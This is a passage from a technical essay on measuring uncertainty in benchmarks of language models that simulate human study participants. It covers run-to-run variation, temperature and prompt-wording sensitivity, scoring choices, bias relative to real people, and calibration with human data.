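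The count overstates the importance of run-to-run variation because the standard deviation across runs describes a single run, while the bootstrap standard error describes the average of five. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 makes the two comparable, and it is then larger than the standard error in only 8 of the 28 combinations. Neither source of variation is always negligible, so evaluators have to measure both. But most of the run-to-run variation here may be ordinary randomness in separate answers, which a participant-level bootstrap captures in a simulated study.

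GPT-OSS-120B with worked examples in its prompt had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.6 F1 points on the first dataset, while every other combination on that dataset had 0.4 or less. Given how many transactions the model flagged, the standard deviation could hardly have exceeded 0.25 if its answers had varied independently, so something must have affected many answers in the same run.

The published error counts show that 10.4% of the requests in one of the five runs returned nothing. The scoring program counted these as "not illicit". The average failure rate over all five runs was 2.1%, so nearly all the failures were in that one run. Its F1 works out at 47.4, while the other four must have averaged about 51.0. That difference alone gives a standard deviation of 1.6 across the five runs.

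The same accident could easily happen to simulated participants. If a tenth of the calls fail in one run of the false-consensus questionnaire, 32 of the 320 participants are missing. Dropping them changes the PAS because the study is smaller, and recording them as refusals shifts the answers of a whole group. A bootstrap of any other run would not reveal the problem. Evaluators can catch and fix it with little effort by reporting the number of failed calls for each run and repeating those calls before they compute a score.

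## Changes of prompt, temperature and analysis settings

Unlike repeated runs, a sensitivity test changes a setting while keeping the study and the model the same. The setting may be one that should not matter, such as the exact wording of the prompt, or one that researchers choose freely, such as the temperature. The evaluator compares the change in the score with the bootstrap standard error. If each run has a standard error of 0.01, a gap of more than 0.028 between two runs suggests that something besides participant noise affects the score, though not necessarily the setting that the evaluator changed.

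### Temperature

In the first version of HumanStudy-Bench, from January 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the model Mistral Small Creative at five temperatures. In a revision they used Gemma 4 26b instead. The table shows total scores.

| Temperature | Mistral, demographics | Gemma, blank | Gemma, role-play | Gemma, demographics | Gemma, backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.382 | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.427 | 0.471 |
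| 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.336 | 0.381 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.346 | 0.362 | 0.390 | 0.488 |
| 0.7 | 0.305 | 0.311 | 0.330 | 0.323 | 0.431 |
| 1.0 | 0.393 | 0.321 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.426 |

Mistral's total changed by 0.083 to 0.095 at every step. Its bootstrap standard error was 0.0098 at temperature 1.0, so each change was six to seven times the standard error of a difference. The changes were also large compared with the effects that the benchmark is meant to detect. For example, Liu and colleagues later found that adding demographics to the role-play prompt raised the total by 0.034 on average.

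Liu and colleagues nevertheless judged the effect of temperature to be minimal. Their tests compared only 0.1 with 1.0, which leaves out both of the low scores. The tests also could not have produced a significant result at the 5% level. Their p-values, 0.31 and 0.69, match 5/16 and 11/16, which a one-sided signed-rank test gives with four pairs, apparently the four agent designs. The smallest p-value such a test can produce is 1/16, or about 0.06.

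A real effect of temperature would be unlikely to zigzag like this. For a one-word answer, temperature T raises the odds of one word over another to the power 1/T. If a model answers yes 90% of the time at temperature 1.0, it does so 98.8% of the time at 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.3 and 0.1. As temperature falls, the share of yes answers moves in only one direction, and it hardly changes between 0.3 and 0.1 unless the two answers are nearly tied. A study's score can rise and then fall, because it depends on the gap between conditions. But for the total to fall, rise, fall and rise again, several studies' scores would have to change direction at different temperatures.

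A shared run effect is another possible explanation, since each temperature had only one run. The scores form two tight groups, three between 0.382 and 0.394 and two at 0.299 and 0.305, and within each group they agree as well as the bootstrap predicts. This looks more like a condition that was present in two runs and absent in three than gradual drift, although five numbers can easily form a pattern by chance. With backstories, the cognition score also dipped at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7. Independent accidents in single runs would probably not affect both designs at the same temperatures.

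The cause could also be a threshold in the scoring. The total fell by 0.09, so the 12 study scores together lost about one point, and the losses were in cognition and social psychology. A few tests flipping from agreement to disagreement could account for that. But if participants' answers had been close to such a threshold at temperature 1.0, some redraws would have crossed it and the bootstrap error would have been larger, unless the participants all gave the same answer and crossed the threshold together, for example by all answering 71 instead of 72.

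A processing fault would fit the two groups well. Failed calls, or answers in a format the program could not read, might have affected the runs at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7. The later version of the benchmark uses a separate DeepSeek model to rewrite free-text answers into a fixed format, and instructs it not to fill in missing answers. If this step fails for one batch, the score changes even though the participants behaved as before.

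One run per temperature can't separate these explanations. The score at temperature t is

S_t = μ + f(t) + u_t + e_t

where f(t) is the effect of temperature, u_t is everything else peculiar to that run, and e_t is the participants' noise. The bootstrap estimates only the size of e_t. The five scores contain one value of f(t) + u_t for each temperature, and any division between the two terms fits equally well. With three runs per temperature, in mixed order, the spread within each temperature would show how large u_t and e_t are together. The ten extra passes would cost at most about $104 at the benchmark's published prices. Counting the failed and unreadable answers in the existing runs would be cheaper still, and might settle the matter.

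The Gemma results don't repeat Mistral's zigzag, but in all four designs the score on the strategic games was lowest at temperature 0.7. It fell by 0.11 to 0.20 between 0.5 and 0.7, then recovered at least partly at 1.0. If each design's lowest score came at a random temperature, all four would come at the same temperature about once in 125 times. The four low scores therefore probably have a common cause, which could be the temperature or something else, such as the day on which the four runs took place.

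The cognition scores fell sharply at temperature 1.0, again in all four designs. These lower scores match those on the main leaderboard to two decimals, so they probably came from the leaderboard run rather than a new run for the temperature test. Scores in the other domains differ between the two tables. The backstory total is 0.426 in one and 0.387 in the other, at the same nominal settings. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness in the model's word choice "behaves more like noise than a tunable knob". If so, this noise is several times larger than the bootstrap standard errors of 0.006 to 0.016 that they later published for this model under revised scoring.

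### Equivalent wordings

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the demographic prompt twice without changing its information. Each version changed the opening sentence, the layout of the demographics and the task instructions all at once. They tried the three wordings on two models and two studies, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest study score. For the later account they repeated the test, revised the scoring and added the gap across the four agent designs. All figures are in percentage points:

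| Model and study | Three wordings, first test | Three wordings, repeat | Four designs, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, pluralistic ignorance | 1.9 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 8.8 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, pluralistic ignorance | 4.1 | 13.3 | 24.4 |

In the repeat, Liu and colleagues found that wording always mattered less than agent design. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four scores usually have a wider range than three. If the scores were pure noise, the range of four would be about 1.2 times as wide on average, so chance is enough to explain the 2.4 and 3.2 points in the top row.

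The first test and the repeat also differ in where wording matters. DeepSeek's anchoring score was the most sensitive to wording of the four in the first test and the least sensitive in the repeat. Revised scoring may explain part of this change, but each wording had only one run per test, so the change also includes participant noise and run effects.

For these two models with demographics, the published errors of the totals imply a typical standard error of roughly 4.5 points per study. If wording had no effect, three scores with that error would still have an average range of 7.6 points, and a range of 13.3 or more about 9% of the time. The 24.4 points across designs would be far outside the noise. But the pluralistic-ignorance study has 468 participants, so its error may well be smaller than average, and then the 13.3 points would reflect a real effect. Running each wording three times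 would show whether they do.

### Scoring choices

Tests of the scoring rule are easier to interpret because the evaluator can reanalyse the same answers, so any change in the result comes entirely from the new rule.

PAS starts from even odds of an effect. With odds of three to one instead, the probability of an effect in the simulated false-consensus data would rise from 0.18 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues applied this change to all forty configurations, for both human and simulated evidence, and tried several others:

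| Change in the scoring | Average change in the total | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Expect smaller or larger effects | up to 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Effect three times less likely beforehand | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| Effect three times more likely beforehand | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| Another Bayes factor for tables of counts | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The largest change is bigger than the bootstrap standard error of every configuration, but the rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Changing the prior shifts most configurations similarly, so it matters much more to someone who reads 0.5 as "agrees half the time" than to someone comparing configurations.

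Larger revisions can reverse a conclusion, and bootstrap standard errors don't account for their effect. In Liu and colleagues' earlier account, a mixture of ten models scored 0.27 to 0.37, significantly below the typical single model. In their later account, it scored 0.522, higher than nine of the ten models. Between the two, they changed how they averaged the tests, which hypotheses they scored, and whether they drew a new model for each trial or for each participant.

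### Hundreds of configurations

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins simulated 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one comparing gut feelings toward African-Americans and European-Americans. The 252 versions of the simulation combined nine models, two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures (depending on the model), three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions among calls.

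| Outcome | Human data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| Rank correlation between real and simulated scores, just-world beliefs | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| The same, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance between the distributions, just-world beliefs | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| The same, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The distances are fractions of the scale's width. The human column gives the distance between random halves of the human sample. The simulated ranges for distances cover the central 95% of configurations.

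Some of this spread is participant noise. A correlation near zero from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so the correlations from 232 usable configurations that differed only by such noise would span about 0.6, compared with the observed 1.18. Ranges grow with the number of configurations, so the standard deviation is a better comparison. Among the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.37, more than three times the standard error.

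Changing one setting by a single step gives less conclusive results. With one model and prompt, the correlation was 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18 at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the samples were independent, the difference between two of these correlations would have a standard error of about 0.15, so only the change from 1 to 1.5 is clearly too large to be chance. Cummins did not repeat individual configurations, so the experiment does not directly measure how much each result would vary if repeated.

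No configuration was best on every measure. Those that ranked people's just-world beliefs more accurately tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the questionnaires.

Cummins then repeated one of the election-survey studies by Argyle and colleagues with 66 configurations and 500 respondents, measuring how closely the pattern of associations among 11 answers correlated with the human pattern. The correlation was 0.72 in the original simulation. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 usable configurations, and from 0.23 to 0.78 across those with at least 100 complete simulated respondents. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full background information did best in this study, but in the first study it was in the bottom third at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires.

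### Why more data do not remove this error

Messing explains in general terms why a large sample gives no protection. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

Var = σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_judge / M + interactions

for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. With one wording and one judge, the second and third terms stay the same however large N becomes. For simulated participants, N is the number of participants, and the wording behaves like a shared run effect that is the same in every run. Even repeated runs then cannot reveal it.

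Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Language models replaced the people as judges, and the true value was the average over three judges and five prompt wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches they covered the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that one combination.

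A setting's interactions can matter even when it has little effect on average. In Messing's safety benchmark, prompt wording had almost no effect by itself, but 12.4% of the variance came from wordings affecting some judges differently from others. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items. With simulated participants, a new wording could help one model and hurt another, which would change their ranking but not the average score.

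An evaluator can reduce the wording term without simulating more people by giving each participant a randomly chosen wording. With many wordings, the bootstrap measures their effects as differences between participants, but three wordings would be too few clusters for it to do this.

### Sensitivity range or standard error

Not every standard error should include all this variation. It is legitimate to measure a published configuration with a fixed prompt and temperature, and runs at other temperatures do not repeat that measurement. Messing recommends reporting the influence of deliberately chosen settings as sensitivity alongside the score. An interval that allows for new judges and prompts is too wide when the panel of judges and prompts is fixed. In Messing's simulations, such intervals had coverage of 99 to 100%.

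The range of settings to include also has no natural boundary. In a multiple-choice test, Messing found that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the program cut off many answers. Including this prompt and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded it because it did not ask for the same kind of answer. If a standard error rises sharply when someone adds a defective prompt, it reflects the choice of prompts more than the model.

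Wording belongs in the standard error when the claim goes beyond the words used. "Demographic prompts improve agreement" is a claim about a kind of prompt, and the three wordings are a small sample of that kind. The DeepSeek scores on pluralistic ignorance show how much this matters. A range of 13.3 points across three wordings corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.9 points, which already includes participant noise. With the rough estimate of 4.5 points for that noise, the errors are:

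| Claim | Scores used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with this exact wording | One wording | 0.045 |
| Average agreement with these three wordings | All three | 0.026 |
| Agreement with equivalent wordings in general | One wording | 0.079 |
| Agreement with equivalent wordings in general | All three | 0.045 |

The last two figures are very uncertain, because three wordings give little information about the spread of all possible ones. For temperature and scoring priors, nobody has a population of settings in mind, so it is better to report the score at each plausible setting. Cummins recommends choosing these settings in advance and plotting the results for all of them.

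The fixed-configuration defence also fails if the researcher chose the configuration for its high score. Suppose the five Mistral scores differed only by chance, with their observed standard deviation of 0.048. The highest of five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would inflate the score by 0.056, or nearly six bootstrap standard errors. Running the chosen configuration again and reporting the new score removes this bias, provided that the chance errors in the two runs are independent.

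A configuration chosen using human data needs to be checked on human data that was not used to choose it. Cummins split the 85 people in two and chose the configuration that best matched the correlation in one half. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. With so few people, the human correlation differed a lot between the halves (0.165 and 0.357). The same procedure worked much better with the 500 survey respondents, where the chosen configuration's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

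## Errors that more simulated participants cannot reduce

A simulation can give the same result in every run and under every wording and still be wrong about people. Suppose 40% of people would answer yes to a question, and a language model playing those people answers yes 60% of the time. As an estimate of the human share, the average of N simulated answers has a typical (root mean squared) error of

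√(0.20² + 0.24 / N)

The first term is the gap between the model and the population. The second is participant noise, the only part that the bootstrap estimates. Going from 10 to 1,000 simulated participants lowers the bootstrap standard error from 0.155 to 0.015, but it lowers the typical error only from 0.25 to 0.20. A random sample of six people also has a standard error of 0.20, so on this question no number of simulated participants can give a more accurate estimate than six randomly sampled people.

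The table shows what happens to an ordinary 95% interval, with coverage calculated from the binomial probabilities.

| Simulated answers | Typical interval | Coverage of the model's 60% | Coverage of the human 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | 90% | 62% |
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 94% | 41% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 95% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 95% | 0% |

The coverage experiments described earlier correspond to the third column, because they treat the simulated source as the truth. A method can therefore perform perfectly in these experiments and still produce the results in the last column.

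PAS is meant to measure this gap, so the gap is not an error in the score. A configuration that disagrees with people gets a low PAS, and a small standard error only makes that low score more certain. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast with the role-play prompt has the smallest bootstrap standard error of the forty configurations, 0.0034, and the second-lowest total, 0.372.

The gap becomes an error when someone treats a simulated result as a finding about people. Liu and colleagues found that where the human study showed an effect in one direction, 50% of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, excluding cases where the human effect was very small. In the pluralistic-ignorance study, for instance, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with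 campus drinking than themselves, while the median simulated difference was 0.63.

### How many people a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, proposed limiting the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to include the human result. Their method needs a set of similar questions that people have already answered:

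1. Have the model answer each question many times, with a randomly drawn persona each time.
2. For every k, compute a 95% interval from the first k simulated answers to each question, and widen it by a factor of √C. Huang and colleagues use C = 2.
3. Count the questions on which the interval misses the average human answer.
4. Choose the largest k at which the interval misses no more than 2.5% of the questions, provided that this also holds for every smaller k.
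5. For a new question, generate k answers and compute the interval in the same way.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true population value, the sample average has about an even chance of being farther from the interval than that value is, in which case the interval misses it too. The count therefore includes at least about half of the real misses. The widening in step 2 is necessary because an interval centred on the wrong value has less than 95% coverage at every sample size.

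Huang and colleagues interpret k/C as the number of real people whose survey answers would be as informative about the population as the model's. They compare the model to a call centre with a hidden staff of real people, where each query reaches a random staff member. Someone who calls a million times learns the staff's opinions very precisely, but learns no more about the population than a survey of the staff would show.

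The study tested eight models, none newer than GPT-5 mini from 2025, on two datasets. The first has 385 opinion questions from American surveys, each answered by at least 400 people. The second has 412 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a British learning platform, each answered by at least 100 pupils. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, followed by those of DeepSeek-V3 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were about as informative as those of 20 pupils or fewer.

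Even these numbers flatter the models, because the experiments used a very cautious interval. It extends on each side of the average by

s · √(2C · ln(4/α) / k) + 7CM · ln(4/α) / (3(k − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, M is the length of the answer scale and α is 0.05. A worth of 58 people means k = 116. On the opinion scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the second term alone is then 0.36, and with s = 0.5 the interval extends 0.55 on each side. An ordinary 95% interval from 58 people with the same spread extends only 0.13. For mathematics, k = 40 makes the second term 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the interval rules out very little. The numbers are useful for comparing models and subjects, but a simulation "worth 58 people" can be much less accurate than a poll of 58 people.

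The method also assumes that the new question is a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, and that the data for different questions are independent. The second assumption does not quite hold for the mathematics data. In those data, 2,287 pupils gave 443,433 answers, or about 194 each, so an unusual group of pupils would affect many questions at once.

The coverage guarantee is an average over questions, so the interval can fail badly on a particular question. With m known questions, the guaranteed coverage is roughly 95% minus √(2/m). Huang and colleagues chose k on three fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. They used 231 opinion questions to choose k, which guarantees only 86% coverage. On the remaining questions, however, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less.

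If HumanStudy-Bench's 12 studies were the known questions, the guarantee would fall to 54%. A single miss would be 8% of the studies, so k would have to be small enough to avoid any misses. Researchers also rarely draw the new experiment they want to simulate at random from a pool of classic ones.

### Errors in the human reference

The participant-level bootstrap holds the human results fixed. Weak human evidence lowers h, the probability of a human effect, which changes the PAS but does not directly add to its standard error. In the lieutenant experiment, redrawing the simulated participants gave a standard error of about 0.19. Also redrawing the 42 human participants would raise it to about 0.23.

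Human sampling error matters less when two configurations face the same human data. On a single test with the two-state formula, the difference between their scores is

PAS₁ − PAS₂ = (2h − 1) · (a₁ − a₂)

Another human sample with weaker evidence would shrink this difference, but it would reverse the order only if h fell below 0.5. The order of totals over many tests can reverse more easily, because a new human sample could shrink the differences on tests where one configuration leads and leave the others unchanged.

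The simulated human replications mentioned at the start averaged 0.848, which serves as a noise ceiling for PAS. In the companion account, Liu and colleagues had described the ceiling as close to 1 because they had selected studies with strong evidence. The later simulation shows that several of the published results are too weak to support a ceiling that high.

They also estimated a ceiling for the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), the benchmark's concordance coefficient for effect sizes. The ECS is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between human and simulated effects, measured on a common scale, to the mean squared difference expected if they were uncorrelated. Identical effects score 1 and uncorrelated effects score about 0.

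The ECS ceiling was 0.928 in the companion account and 0.972 in the later one. Much of the difference probably arises because the companion account compared pairs of simulated replications, so both sides were noisy, while the later account compared one replication with the published result. With the noise implied by 0.972, comparing two replications would give about 0.946. Changes in the scored hypotheses may explain the rest. The choice of ceiling hardly matters for judging the models, because the best configuration reached only 0.265 in the companion account and 0.292 in the later one.

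Both ceilings take the published effects as true, which is optimistic. Liu and colleagues list later estimates for three of their effects, and in each case the original is the largest (in units roughly comparable to standard deviations):

| Effect | Original study | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Framing changes the preferred option | 1.05 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.97 |
| Offers are higher when the partner can refuse | 1.58 | 0.40, 0.39, 1.12 |
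| Students think peers are more comfortable with drinking | 1.31 | 0.44, 1.04, 0.70 |

A simulation with an effect of 0.4 in the bargaining study would match two of the three later estimates, but ECS would penalise it for missing the reference value of 1.58. PAS has a similar problem when the original evidence is modest. If new human participants in the lieutenant experiment showed half the original difference, χ² would fall from 9.5 to about 2.4, and they would get a PAS of only about 0.35. Simulating more participants, or redrawing them more often, would not show that the reference was too high.

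### Why matching averages is not enough

A model that matches people on one measure may not match them on another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that simulated averages can resemble human averages even when the variation, subgroup patterns and regression results differ.

One of these findings comes from the 2024 study in which the same survey prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 play 7,530 respondents to a large American election survey and rate their feelings toward parties and social groups. Every average rating was within one human standard deviation of the human average, but the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones. In regressions of the ratings on traits such as age and party, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32%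 of those had the opposite sign. Based on the simulated data, a survey on partisan hostility would need only 33 respondents, nearly ten times fewer than the number based on the human data.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, but generalising from one success is still a problem. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of dealing with it. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human results agree in one setting, then rely on the simulation alone in a related setting. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the new setting and use them to correct the simulation.

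Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting. They consider it useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiments to run with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis. In the largest replication exercise they review, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so a significant simulated effect is, on its own, weak evidence of a significant effect in people.

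A total score on HumanStudy-Bench is heuristic evidence. It can justify trying a configuration on a new study, but not treating the simulated result as confirmed.

### What calibration with human data buys

Calibration works with pairs, each consisting of a person's real answer Y and the model's prediction Ŷ for that same person. A method called prediction-powered inference combines n such pairs with predictions for N further people who have not answered:

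estimate = λ · (average of the N predictions) + average of (Y − λŶ) over the n pairs

The weight λ determines how much the predictions affect the estimate. Suppose λ is 1 and the model predicts that 60% of 10,000 people would say yes. Among 100 people who answered, 42% said yes, while the model had predicted 61%. The correction is therefore −19 points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 41%. This correction removes the model's bias, however large, provided that the 100 people come from the same population as the 10,000.

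The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and real answers. With the best choice of λ, the variance falls by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With unlimited predictions, a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and answers reduces the variance by 25%, so 100 people give as much precision as 133 would without the model. The equivalent number is 278 at a correlation of 0.8 and only 101 at 0.1. A poor choice of λ can increase the variance. If predictions and answers vary equally and correlate at 0.1, setting λ to 1 makes the variance 1.8 times as large as it would be without the model.

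For an experiment, the predictions have to identify who answers above or below the average of their own condition. A model that only knows the difference between conditions has a correlation of zero in this sense. Wang and colleagues tested this with "digital twins", simulated participants that each represent a particular real person. The twins came from a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Across 12 experimental contrasts, the median correlation was 0.028. Four of the contrasts show how little it has to do with matching the average effect (effects are in standard deviations):

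| Task | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing test, the twins' effect was close to the human effect, but their answers gave almost no information about individuals. In proportion dominance (a test of whether people care more about the share of lives saved than the number), their effect was slightly in the wrong direction, yet their predictions were the most useful of all. Even these could not have replaced a tenth of the human sample. That requires a correlation above 0.32 (ρ² above 0.1), which none of the 12 contrasts reached.

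These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so a better model might do better. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models and richer profiles on a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where party membership should help prediction. Some measures improved, but this did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

HumanStudy-Bench can't currently use this kind of calibration because it has only the published summaries of the human results, not the individual answers needed to pair with the simulated ones. Even with individual answers, the blank design could not benefit, because nothing in its prompt connects a simulated answer to a particular person.

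When real people are paired with predictions, a bootstrap can estimate the error of the calibrated result, but it must resample each real person together with their prediction and also resample the additional simulated participants. In the example with 100 people and a weak correlation, that error stays near 0.05 no matter how many simulated participants are added.
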